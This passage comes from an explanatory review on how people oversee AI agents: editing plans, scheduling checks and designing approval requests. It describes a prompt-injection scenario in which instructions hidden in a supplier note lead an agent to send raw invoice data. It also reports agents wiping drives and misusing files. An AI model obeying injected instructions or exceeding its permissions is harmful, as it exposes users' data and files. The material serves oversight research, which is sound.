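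Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and gave 15 to a different owner, so they accepted most of what the agent proposed. They also spent 34 percent of the session passively reading output, compared with 54 percent in the chat. It is unclear how much of this difference came from editing the plan, because Cocoa also let people correct each step's output, for example by removing irrelevant papers. No one independently assessed whether the research was better. As with the forecasting experiments, people may value being able to steer the agent even when doing so does not improve the result.

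Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading, developing arguments and deciding what was new about an idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the main innovation and they did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Results from a single session may therefore understate how much of a plan people want to carry out themselves.

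Magentic-UI also allows changes after the work has started, with mixed success. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use it for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Seven edited a plan beforehand, usually to add a personal preference, and ten changed something while the assistant was working. Three were disappointed that it had not taken up their changes. Three, including one of those, thought it excessive to have to approve the new plan after asking for the change themselves. This second approval is useful when the assistant may have misunderstood the request, but it could show only the changed steps. Five people also found the plans wordy or thought single steps contained too much.

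The researchers also tested Magentic-UI on 162 difficult questions with a second language model acting as the user. When this simulated user had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent. This increase does not measure the value of editing plans, because the simulated user also helped when the assistant got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of the tasks.

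### Asking for a change or making it by hand

A user who wants a different plan can describe the change and let the assistant rewrite the steps, or edit the steps herself. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, compared these options with 13 employees of an industry research lab. (Zeyu He led this work and Gaole He the six-task experiment.) The participants answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, and started each time from a plan that could contain errors. The plan appeared as a diagram of linked steps. In the simpler of two versions of the system, people could type feedback on the whole plan or edit the diagram by hand, and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

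| | Text feedback | Editing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| It took a lot of mental effort | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| The result matched what I intended | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Typing requests was a little easier, but editing by hand got people closer to what they wanted. Both differences are small for a sample of 13 people, all of whom used language models daily. They typed requests for large changes, then fixed details by hand. Of their 178 typed messages, 169 gave specific instructions, such as splitting a particular step, and only 9 described a problem for the assistant to solve, so people usually still had to work out the correction themselves when they typed.

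The fuller version also let people type feedback on selected steps only, or have the assistant merge or split steps. Five participants liked the automatic merging and splitting best, four preferred feedback on selected steps, four preferred feedback on the whole plan, and nobody chose editing by hand. But participants answered 63.5 percent of questions correctly with the fuller version, compared with 71.2 percent with the other version, a difference of about 4 answers out of 52. The extra ways to edit did not improve the plans, though the sample is too small to show that they made them worse.

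Some participants avoided asking the assistant to rewrite a whole plan. One compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would wreck parts that already worked. To see how often this happens, the researchers took 200 correct plans, broke them in 1,150 ways and had a language model repair them from written instructions. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left 97 to 100 percent of the other steps unchanged. On the maths problems, 84 percent of the plans repaired this way gave the right answer, compared with 55 percent when the model saw and rewrote only the selected steps. Restricting the rewrite protected the rest of the plan but often left the new steps poorly connected to it.

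The instructions in this test identified the faulty steps exactly, whereas people are usually vaguer. Still, the test suggests that an assistant should consider the whole plan when it makes a change and then highlight what changed, as one participant requested. Highlighting might also help with fatigue. At first, ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan carefully before running it, but many checked less in the second half of their sessions and accepted results that merely looked plausible.

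### What stronger models change

The six-task experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both Cocoa and the 2026 user study used GPT-4o to draft plans. Both models are far weaker than the assistants of late 2026. He, Kim and colleagues measured how much the model matters by having three models draft plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5.

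As with extracted details, whether people's changes help overall depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. Let *f* be the share of plans that are faulty, *r* the share of faulty plans that users repair, and *s* the share of sound plans that they spoil. Then:

```
change in the share of sound plans = f × r − (1 − f) × s
```

Suppose, for illustration, that users repair half the faulty plans and spoil 5 percent of the sound ones. With editing, the number of sound plans would then rise by about 10 per 100 readable plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3 per 100 from GPT-4o-mini, but fall by about 4 per 100 from GPT-5-mini. The success rates in the six-task experiment, and the specific faults people had to find, are therefore a poor basis for judging current assistants. The harm from needless edits may matter more now, unless the assistant warns users when a change would break the plan.

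A better model may not make people better at judging plans, because its mistakes may be subtler as well as rarer. Reading a long plan takes effort whichever model wrote it, although a better model may be able to write a shorter one.

These fault rates count only technical errors. A plan to email the client is technically sound even if the traveller wants to write to the client herself, and a model cannot take this preference into account unless she has stated it. Most of the people who edited plans in Magentic-UI were adding such preferences, which they could do without understanding the tools. The six-task experiment used fixed requests and scored plans against fixed answers, so it could not measure the benefit of adding preferences. Researchers could repeat it with a current model, let people plan something of their own, and ask them afterwards whether the assistant had done anything they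 did not want.

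## How often an assistant should stop for a check

Once the traveller has accepted a plan for the Charlotte trip, the assistant can carry it out without stopping or pause for her to check the results. Pausing after every step saves her little effort, but if the assistant pauses only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything that followed. Researchers have tried to calculate the best compromise, first for a single action and later for whole tasks.

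### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a Microsoft assistant called LookOut. Whenever someone opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the person wanted one, or did nothing.

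Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

```
expected utility of acting = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted
```

The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, with different values. Suppose the assistant is considering whether to put the client meeting in the traveller's calendar. These values are illustrative:

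| | She wants it | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the meeting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Asking is worth 0.9 in both cases because the question costs her the same small effort whatever she answers. To find the thresholds, set the expected utilities equal:

```
do nothing or ask:   0.5p + 1.0(1 − p) = 0.9   →   p = 0.20
ask or act:          1.0p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.9   →   p = 0.67
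```

The assistant should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the meeting added is below 20 percent, ask if it is between 20 and 67 percent, and add the meeting if it is higher. An unwanted email to the client would be much worse than an unwanted calendar entry. If the unwanted email has a value of 0, compared with 0.7 for the unwanted calendar entry, the assistant needs to be 90 percent sure that the user wants the email before sending it without asking.

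If asking a question causes the same loss *c* whatever the answer, and an unwanted action causes a loss *L*, the upper threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. The assistant should act without asking only when *p* is above this threshold.

The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. As Horvitz points out, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a hurry is worse off if the assistant does nothing, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let people set the two thresholds. It also waited longer after a long email, to give people time to read it. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of picking a day.

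This rule covers one action at a time. In a longer task, a single check can cover several steps, and the harm a mistake does depends on how much work the assistant has built on it.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct and redo

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel in New York and filling an online cart with pizza ingredients. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said being able to take over at any time did not help much, because they still did not know when to look. In one common error, the agent's log listed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July.

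The participants usually handled errors in the same way. They first checked whether the latest result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that point. They checked the result in all 40 runs, looked for the first wrong step in 35 and made a correction in 33.

The researchers turned this pattern into an equation for the expected time a task still needs. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time is:

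```
T(i, j) =   confirm(j)
          + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
          + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
              P(the first error is at step m)
              × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

V(i) = the lowest T(i, j) for any later step j
```

The first line is the time for the check. The second line covers the case where the check finds no error, and *V*(*j*) is the expected time from there to the end of the task. The remaining lines cover every place where the first error could be. The user examines each step up to the error and corrects the error, and the assistant redoes that step and everything after it. Only the steps before the error then count as confirmed, because the assistant could make another mistake when it redoes the rest.

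The equation is easiest to solve backwards. The user always checks after the last step, and if that check finds no error, the remaining time is zero. From this, one can calculate the best schedule when only the last step is unconfirmed, then when the last two are, and so on back to the start. This method, called dynamic programming, gives the best next check for every starting point, so the assistant can look up a new schedule after an error and only has to recalculate if the plan changes.

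### A two-step example

In this example, a task has two steps, and the assistant gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The user needs 5 seconds to confirm a result and 5 seconds to diagnose each step, and the assistant needs 20 seconds to redo each step. The calculation leaves out the first run, which takes equally long under any schedule, and the time to explain a correction, since the user has to correct each error whenever she finds it.

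Working backwards, suppose the user has already confirmed step 1. She checks step 2, and there is a 10 percent chance that she has to diagnose it, wait while the assistant redoes it and check again:

```
V(1) = 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + V(1))                            →  V(1) = 8.3 seconds
```

From the start of the task, she can check after each step or only at the end:

```
each step:  T = 5 + 0.9 × 8.3 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + T)          →  T = 16.7 seconds
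only end:   T = 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 40 + T)
                  + 0.09 × (10 + 20 + 8.3)                  →  T = 14.4 seconds
```

If the user checks only at the end, a mistake in step 1 means the assistant has to redo both steps, which takes 40 seconds. The probability that step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong is 0.09. In that case, she examines both steps, but the assistant redoes only the second.

| Reliability per step | Check each step | Check only at the end |
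|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 60% | 50.0 seconds | 60.3 seconds |

These figures assume she follows the same rule after an error. The two rules take equally long when reliability is about 83 percent. Above that, the extra check takes more time than it saves.

Steps can also differ in reliability. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, five steps have reliabilities of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. Solving the equation shows that the fastest schedule has one check after step 2 and another at the end. The first check covers both of the least reliable steps, catching a mistake in either before the assistant starts step 3.

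### The experiment with 48 people

To test the model, the researchers built a simulated agent that made errors at fixed places. The 48 participants, all from a university community, supervised it while it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task twice, once with checks the model scheduled and once with only a check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Assumed reliability per step | Time saved by scheduled checks |
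|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

On average, a task took 228.9 seconds with scheduled checks and 264.7 seconds with a check at the end, which is the 13.54 percent saving mentioned earlier. Eighty-one percent of participants preferred the scheduled checks, and most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

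The saving came almost entirely from early errors. Scheduled checks cut the total time by about 29 percent when the error was early and about 2 percent when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error was late. Someone who checks only at the end finds a late error almost as soon as they would with scheduled checks, and the assistant has little to redo.

With the scheduled checks, people spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38 percent less time because it covered fewer steps. Diagnosis took 17 percent less time and redoing work 22 percent less. Although diagnosis took up only 9 percent of the total time, participants disliked it. After an end check, some felt lost because they didn't know which step to examine.

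The 13.54 percent is probably higher than users would save in practice, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the assumed reliabilities, the assistant would finish about a third of tasks without one, and in those the extra checks only cost time. (Each participant also did one task without an error, but with only one of the two schedules.)

The experiment also didn't test whether people need a model to place the checks. The researchers compared their schedule with randomly placed checks only in a simulation, where the best random schedule was only slightly slower. When the steps are similar, having about the right number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

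### Errors that people miss

The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong and that the user always notices an error at a check. But even in the preliminary study, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 runs. Two were hotel bookings where the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which may not be an error. In the other three, all from Overcooked, participants saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it and overlooked the original mistake.

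People miss far more errors when the result looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some failed a set of automatic tests, and some passed the tests but had a hidden defect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

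The model treats a check as both quick and reliable, but participants in the study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Finding a subtle mistake in a program is harder than noticing a missing item in a shopping cart, though, and only 7 of the 36 participants were advanced programmers. Missing an error also makes it harder to diagnose later. The model assumes everything before a confirmed step is correct, so a user who follows it will look for the mistake only among the later steps.

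Recent failures may keep people alert for a short time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task where the agent had visibly failed. When a task without a defect came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group included just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, people will check less carefully as assistants improve, because visible failures will be rarer.

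The way an assistant presents its work can make errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared three ways of summarizing what an agent had done. Participants found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. In a later test, 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned interface.

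An assistant can also check its own work, but not well enough to replace the user's review. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They almost always checked their results, and when they reported an error they were usually right. But they missed nearly four in ten wrong results and fixed only about half of the errors they found.

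Agents also overlook evidence of their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72 percent of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. An assistant that paused whenever new information contradicted its earlier work might therefore catch some errors sooner than one that paused on a fixed schedule.

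### What better models change

At the reliabilities assumed in the experiment, an assistant would complete only 31 to 34 percent of tasks without an error. Current assistants are more reliable. Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks completed, not the reliability of each step, but a rough estimate is possible if steps fail independently:

```
reliability per step = (share of tasks completed) ^ (1 / number of steps)
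```

Three benchmarks test agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subgoals that the agent must complete in order. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets tasks that typically take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists results on the original 2024 OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take an agent about 30 actions.

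| Benchmark and model | Steps per task | Tasks completed | Estimated reliability per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 | 9.2 subgoals | 75.7% | 97.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 | About 30 actions | 86.0% | 99.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | About 190 actions | 18.5% | 99.1% |

Later models complete more of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A leaderboard kept by the company Steel lists 31.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0 percent for Muse Spark 1.3. Much higher figures are usually partial scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, for example, shows a partial score of 77.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Partial scores are little help in deciding how often to check, because an expense claim with one wrong amount can earn most of the points and still need correcting.

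For short tasks, higher reliability removes most of the reason for intermediate checks. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task at different levels of reliability. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70 percent or lower, and a single check at the end when it reached 99 percent.

Longer tasks bring the checks back. Let *c* be the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to diagnose each step, *r* the time to redo each step and *e* the error rate per step. If the user checks every *n* steps, the checks cost *c*/*n* per step. The chance of an error between two checks is about *e* × *n*, and on average the error is halfway through, so it costs about *n*/2 × (*d* + *r*) to find and redo. The total is lowest when the checks and the errors cost the same amount of time per step, which gives:

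```
best gap between checks ≈ √( 2c / (e × (d + r)) )
```

The image-editing simulation used 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose a step and 10 to redo one. With those times, the best gaps are:

| Error rate per step | Best gap between checks |
|---|---|
| 9% | 4 steps |
| 3% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 12 steps |
| 0.1% | 39 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the gap between checks only about three times as long. A task with 190 actions would need about 15 checks at an error rate of 1 percent, and about 5 at 0.1 percent. As better models take on longer tasks, the number of checks per task could therefore stay the same or rise.

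Fifteen checks is too many for someone who is doing other work in the meantime, partly because the model includes only the time spent on each check, not the time it takes to get back to the interrupted work. If that takes another minute, the best gap between checks at a 1 percent error rate grows from 12 actions to about 30. The model also weights a second of waiting for the assistant the same as a second of careful reading. If waiting doesn't count because users can do something else while the assistant redoes its work, the best gap at a 9 percent error rate roughly doubles.

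The reliability estimates are also uncertain, because errors tend to occur together. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell faster with task length than it would if steps were independent. One model completed 22.2 percent of the long tasks, compared with the 33.0 percent expected from independent steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models and found that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last. The later steps may have been wrong mainly because of earlier mistakes, since agents rarely recovered from a mistake and the first one usually came about a third of the way through. In that case, early checks matter most, as they did in the experiment. If agents instead become less reliable as they go on, that would justify more frequent checks later in a task.

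An assistant could also adjust how often it stops for a check based on its record with a particular user. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark figure and updating it after each success or failure. For example, an assistant could start as if it had got 9 of 10 bookings right. After 20 more correct bookings, its estimated success rate would rise from 90 percent to about 97 percent (29 of 30), and it would ask for fewer checks. One participant described treating a new employee the same way, checking intermediate results until the employee had done the job correctly several times.

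Users may not agree with a schedule of checks based only on reliability. Participants wanted more checks for something important, like a trip, than for groceries, which they expected to need few. But agents often failed at filling a shopping cart, and participants were frustrated when this happened.

### Checks that don't depend on the schedule

In the model, the assistant can always redo a step, and doing so takes only time. That is true of editing an image but not of buying a non-refundable ticket or emailing a client. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the assistant is.

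Horvitz's rule shows why a more reliable assistant still needs these checks. On the earlier figures, a five-second question costs the traveller about 4 cents, and a wrong, non-refundable ticket costs $295. By the formula 1 − *c*/*L*, the assistant should buy the ticket without asking only if it is about 99.99 percent sure that the booking is right. Even if she would catch only half of the wrong bookings, the threshold is still about 99.97 percent. An assistant that is right 99 or 99.5 percent of the time is well below both thresholds.

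The timing of the check also matters more here than in the model, where the user always confirms a step after the assistant has finished it. That is too late for a purchase, so the assistant has to pause after filling in the booking and before paying.

Asking the assistant to reconsider just before it submits a booking can also help. *SEAM* (2026) asked agents that had reached the last page before a booking whether to submit it as it stood. Compared with letting the same agents continue from that page, the question reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered the completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. When the relevant information was in the site's own record and so appeared on that page, harmful bookings fell by 17 to 27 points. Many harmful bookings still went through, so the question can usefully supplement the user's check but not replace it.

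Other checks should depend on what happens during the task. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes a supervising agent that pauses another agent when its tools fail repeatedly, its progress stalls, it encounters something ambiguous, it is about to take a risky irreversible action or it has little confidence in its final result. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) recommends check-ins at major milestones and whenever the AI encounters an ambiguity, with the user helping to choose these points before the work starts. Users in that study wanted a lot of control without constantly managing the AI. The AI can keep working while it waits for an answer, for example by gathering information that will help the user decide.

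These triggers depend on the assistant recognizing that it has a problem, which current agents often fail to do. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents could ask a simulated user when information was missing or contradictory, but they often guessed instead. They also missed messages that changed the task while they were working on it. For now, it is safer to set the most important checks in advance and use the triggers to add more.

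A check can also go out of date. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier approval may no longer apply when an agent resumes its work. The confirm–diagnose–correct–redo model, however, treats a confirmed step as correct for the rest of the task. Suppose the traveller confirms the 22nd of May and the $295 flight, and the assistant then spends 20 minutes comparing hotels. If the fare has risen to $420, or the client has written to move the meeting again, the assistant should ask her again before it pays.

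## What an approval request should show

A pause before payment protects the traveller only if the approval request tells her enough to judge the booking and she reads it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined ask for approval while the agent works. A user who clicks "allow" may understand the action and want it, may not know what it will do, or may just want to dismiss the message. More information can help a user who doesn't understand the action, but it may not help one who has stopped reading, because a longer request takes more effort to read.

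### Five things a request can show

Suppose the traveller has told her assistant to send the client her arrival time, but not to reveal what the trip costs. The assistant saves the booking receipt as trip.pdf and later wants to attach it to the email. Its request could show any of the following:

```
Raw command   send_email(to=CLIENT, attach=trip.pdf)
Details       Email one attachment, trip.pdf, to the client
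Rule          You wrote: "Don't tell the client what the trip costs."
History       14:02  Saved the booking receipt as trip.pdf
              14:09  Wrote an email with the arrival time
Consequence   The client will receive the booking receipt,
              which shows the $295 fare.
```

The command and the details look harmless to the user because she wants the assistant to email the client and trip.pdf is an ordinary file name. The rule reminds her what to look for, but she still needs to know what the file contains. She can work that out from the history if she connects the entry at 14:02 with the attachment. If the request states the consequence, she doesn't have to make that connection herself.

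Raw commands are even harder to judge when the agent works directly on a computer's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. In another example, someone asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The request shows a dense line of shell code, with an option not to be asked again about the editing command in it.

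Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, so at least six reports involved both.

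A clearer request would not have directly helped in the 80 cases with auto-approve, because the user would never have seen it. But Zhong and colleagues think people turn on auto-approve partly because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session, many of which they cannot interpret. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these numbers show how review goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

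Some tools explain a command if the user asks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that pressing Ctrl+E on some requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. The handbook also tells users to check which files or accounts the action affects, whether they can reverse it, whether it could expose a password, and whether the agent could get the same information without changing anything. A good request would include the answers before the user had to ask.

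The most important information also has to be easy to find. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 percent of the practitioners said they focus on the file named in a request, and 25.2 percent on the command or the title. Someone who looks only at the file name in the Charlotte example will see nothing wrong.

### An experiment with four request designs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these kinds of information help. The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers who responded on social media. Each used one of four request designs to make 12 decisions about actions an agent proposed, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the proposed actions were unsafe, meaning they broke a restriction the user had set.

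In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, so only the file's origin shows that sending it is unsafe.

The simplest design showed a short description of the action, and another showed its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions. The last design had the same facts as the log, but it highlighted the relevant events and showed their combined consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice scenario, the consequence was that an attachment made from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. This was not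 labeled a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the restriction.

| Request design | Unsafe actions denied | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload score | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Restriction and log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
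| Restriction and consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

The confidence error, or Brier score, is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. It is 0 for someone who is always certain and always right, and 0.25 for someone who always reports 50 percent confidence.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Participants who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions, while those who also had the details, the restriction and the log approved about a third. With the extra facts, the median decision took more than twice as long and participants reported a much higher workload.

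The last two designs contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of presentation. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions when they saw the consequence and 39 of 120 when they saw the plain log. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that showing the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence statement probably helped, but with 20 people per design, chance could also explain the difference. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, with an interval from almost zero to 11 seconds saved per decision.

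The comparison also does not show which part of the presentation mattered. Highlighting two events in a 12-step log draws people's attention to them, so highlighting alone might have worked as well as the written consequence.

The consequence statement didn't seem to help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either design. One sentence may be too short to explain how private data passed through three files before reaching the attachment.

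People's confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw the consequence than when they saw the log, though this difference might also be due to chance. But Hossain and colleagues point out that the redesigned interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* increased people's false confidence.

All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct, which a real assistant could not guarantee. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account of them, and traces where each file came from. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. If it misses a violation, the user may see a reassuring summary of an unsafe action. The researchers therefore let users open the events behind each statement, and they want the request to show when the record is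 incomplete. They haven't yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary.

### Counting both kinds of error

A request design can stop more unsafe actions just by making people suspicious of every request. Someone who denies every request stops all unsafe actions but makes the assistant useless. In the experiment, the designs that led people to deny more unsafe actions also led them to deny more legitimate ones, so the first column of results alone exaggerates how much their judgement improved.

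Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two things that affect these decisions. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains, sensitivity is how well people can tell the cases apart, and the threshold is how much evidence they need before they act. Here, a person with a low threshold denies a request on slight suspicion. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

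```
d′ = z(share of unsafe actions denied) − z(share of legitimate actions denied)
```

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who denies 84 percent of unsafe actions and 16 percent of legitimate ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone who denies both equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they deny 5 percent of requests or 95 percent, because their decisions don't depend on whether the action is safe.

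Calculated from the published counts, d′, which measures how well people told unsafe actions from legitimate ones, rose across the four designs from 1.26 to 1.45, 1.60 and 1.77. People also became more willing to deny actions. If people with the log had denied legitimate actions as often as those who saw the consequence, but had been no better at telling the two kinds of action apart, they would have denied about 70 percent of unsafe actions instead of 67.5 percent. Greater willingness to deny therefore accounts for about a third of the gap in unsafe actions denied between these two designs. The difference in d′ between them, 0.17, could easily be due to chance.

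The balance between the two errors matters more outside the laboratory, where most actions are legitimate. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests and only 10 are unsafe. If people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, the results would be:

| Request design | d′ | Unsafe actions stopped, of 10 | Legitimate actions denied, of 990 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 4.5 | 83 | 91.2% |
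| Exact details | 1.45 | 5.7 | 99 | 89.7% |
| Restriction and log | 1.60 | 6.8 | 124 | 87.3% |
| Restriction and consequence | 1.77 | 7.6 | 140 | 85.7% |

When 1 percent of actions are unsafe, the designs rank in the opposite order by share of correct decisions. In the experiment, that share rose from 68.3 percent with the short description to 80.8 percent when the request showed the consequence. A user who approved everything would be right 99 percent of the time, more often than users of any of the designs, but would stop no unsafe actions.

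Per 1,000 requests, the fuller request stops about 3 more unsafe actions than the short description, but people wrongly deny about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly 5 more hours deciding. If the traveller values her time at $30 an hour and needs a minute to correct each wrong denial, each extra unsafe action stopped costs her about $55. That is worthwhile to avoid wasting a $295 ticket, but not to avoid a misplaced calendar entry. An assistant could therefore use short requests for minor actions and fuller ones for purchases, messages and deletions.

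These figures use median times as if they were averages, and they depend on people behaving the same way when unsafe actions are rare. Hossain and colleagues doubt that people would, and expect declining attention to become the main risk.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether careful people also read approval requests carefully, in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers usually review an agent's code after the agent has written it. While the agent works, it may also ask to run a command, read a file or contact another service, and some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. For example, an agent could read a password file and still write a good program.

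The researchers asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the 97 others who answered, 67 percent did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but reviewing code carefully does not guarantee care with actions.

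Developers were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, but 21 percent often let the agent read them without close review. For access to the internet and outside services, the figure was 36 percent.

Inspecting diffs, which show exactly which lines of code changed, was the one habit that did go with closer attention to actions. Developers who did this were less likely to wave through four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. To answer an approval request, they have to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet, often while busy with another part of the task. The researchers propose testing requests that preview an action's effects in a similar way. For the Charlotte trip, the preview could show the calendar before and after the new entry.

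Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with coding agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers think some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of reading each request. A general warning about the dangers of agents seems unlikely to improve decisions much.

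The survey is limited because it relied on developers' own reports and did not cover whether a particular approval was a mistake. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible.

### Approval fatigue

Security warnings have had the same problem for years. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reviews a study in which 53 percent of participants clicked through a warning on an online banking site and entered their passwords. In another study, brain scans showed that activity in the areas that process vision fell significantly as people saw warnings repeatedly. People apparently stop looking closely at a message they have seen many times, even before they decide whether to obey it.

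People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Attention partly recovers after a break from the warnings, and changing how they look slows the decline. An assistant could therefore make purchase requests look different from routine ones. But if every request looks unusual, users will presumably get used to that too.

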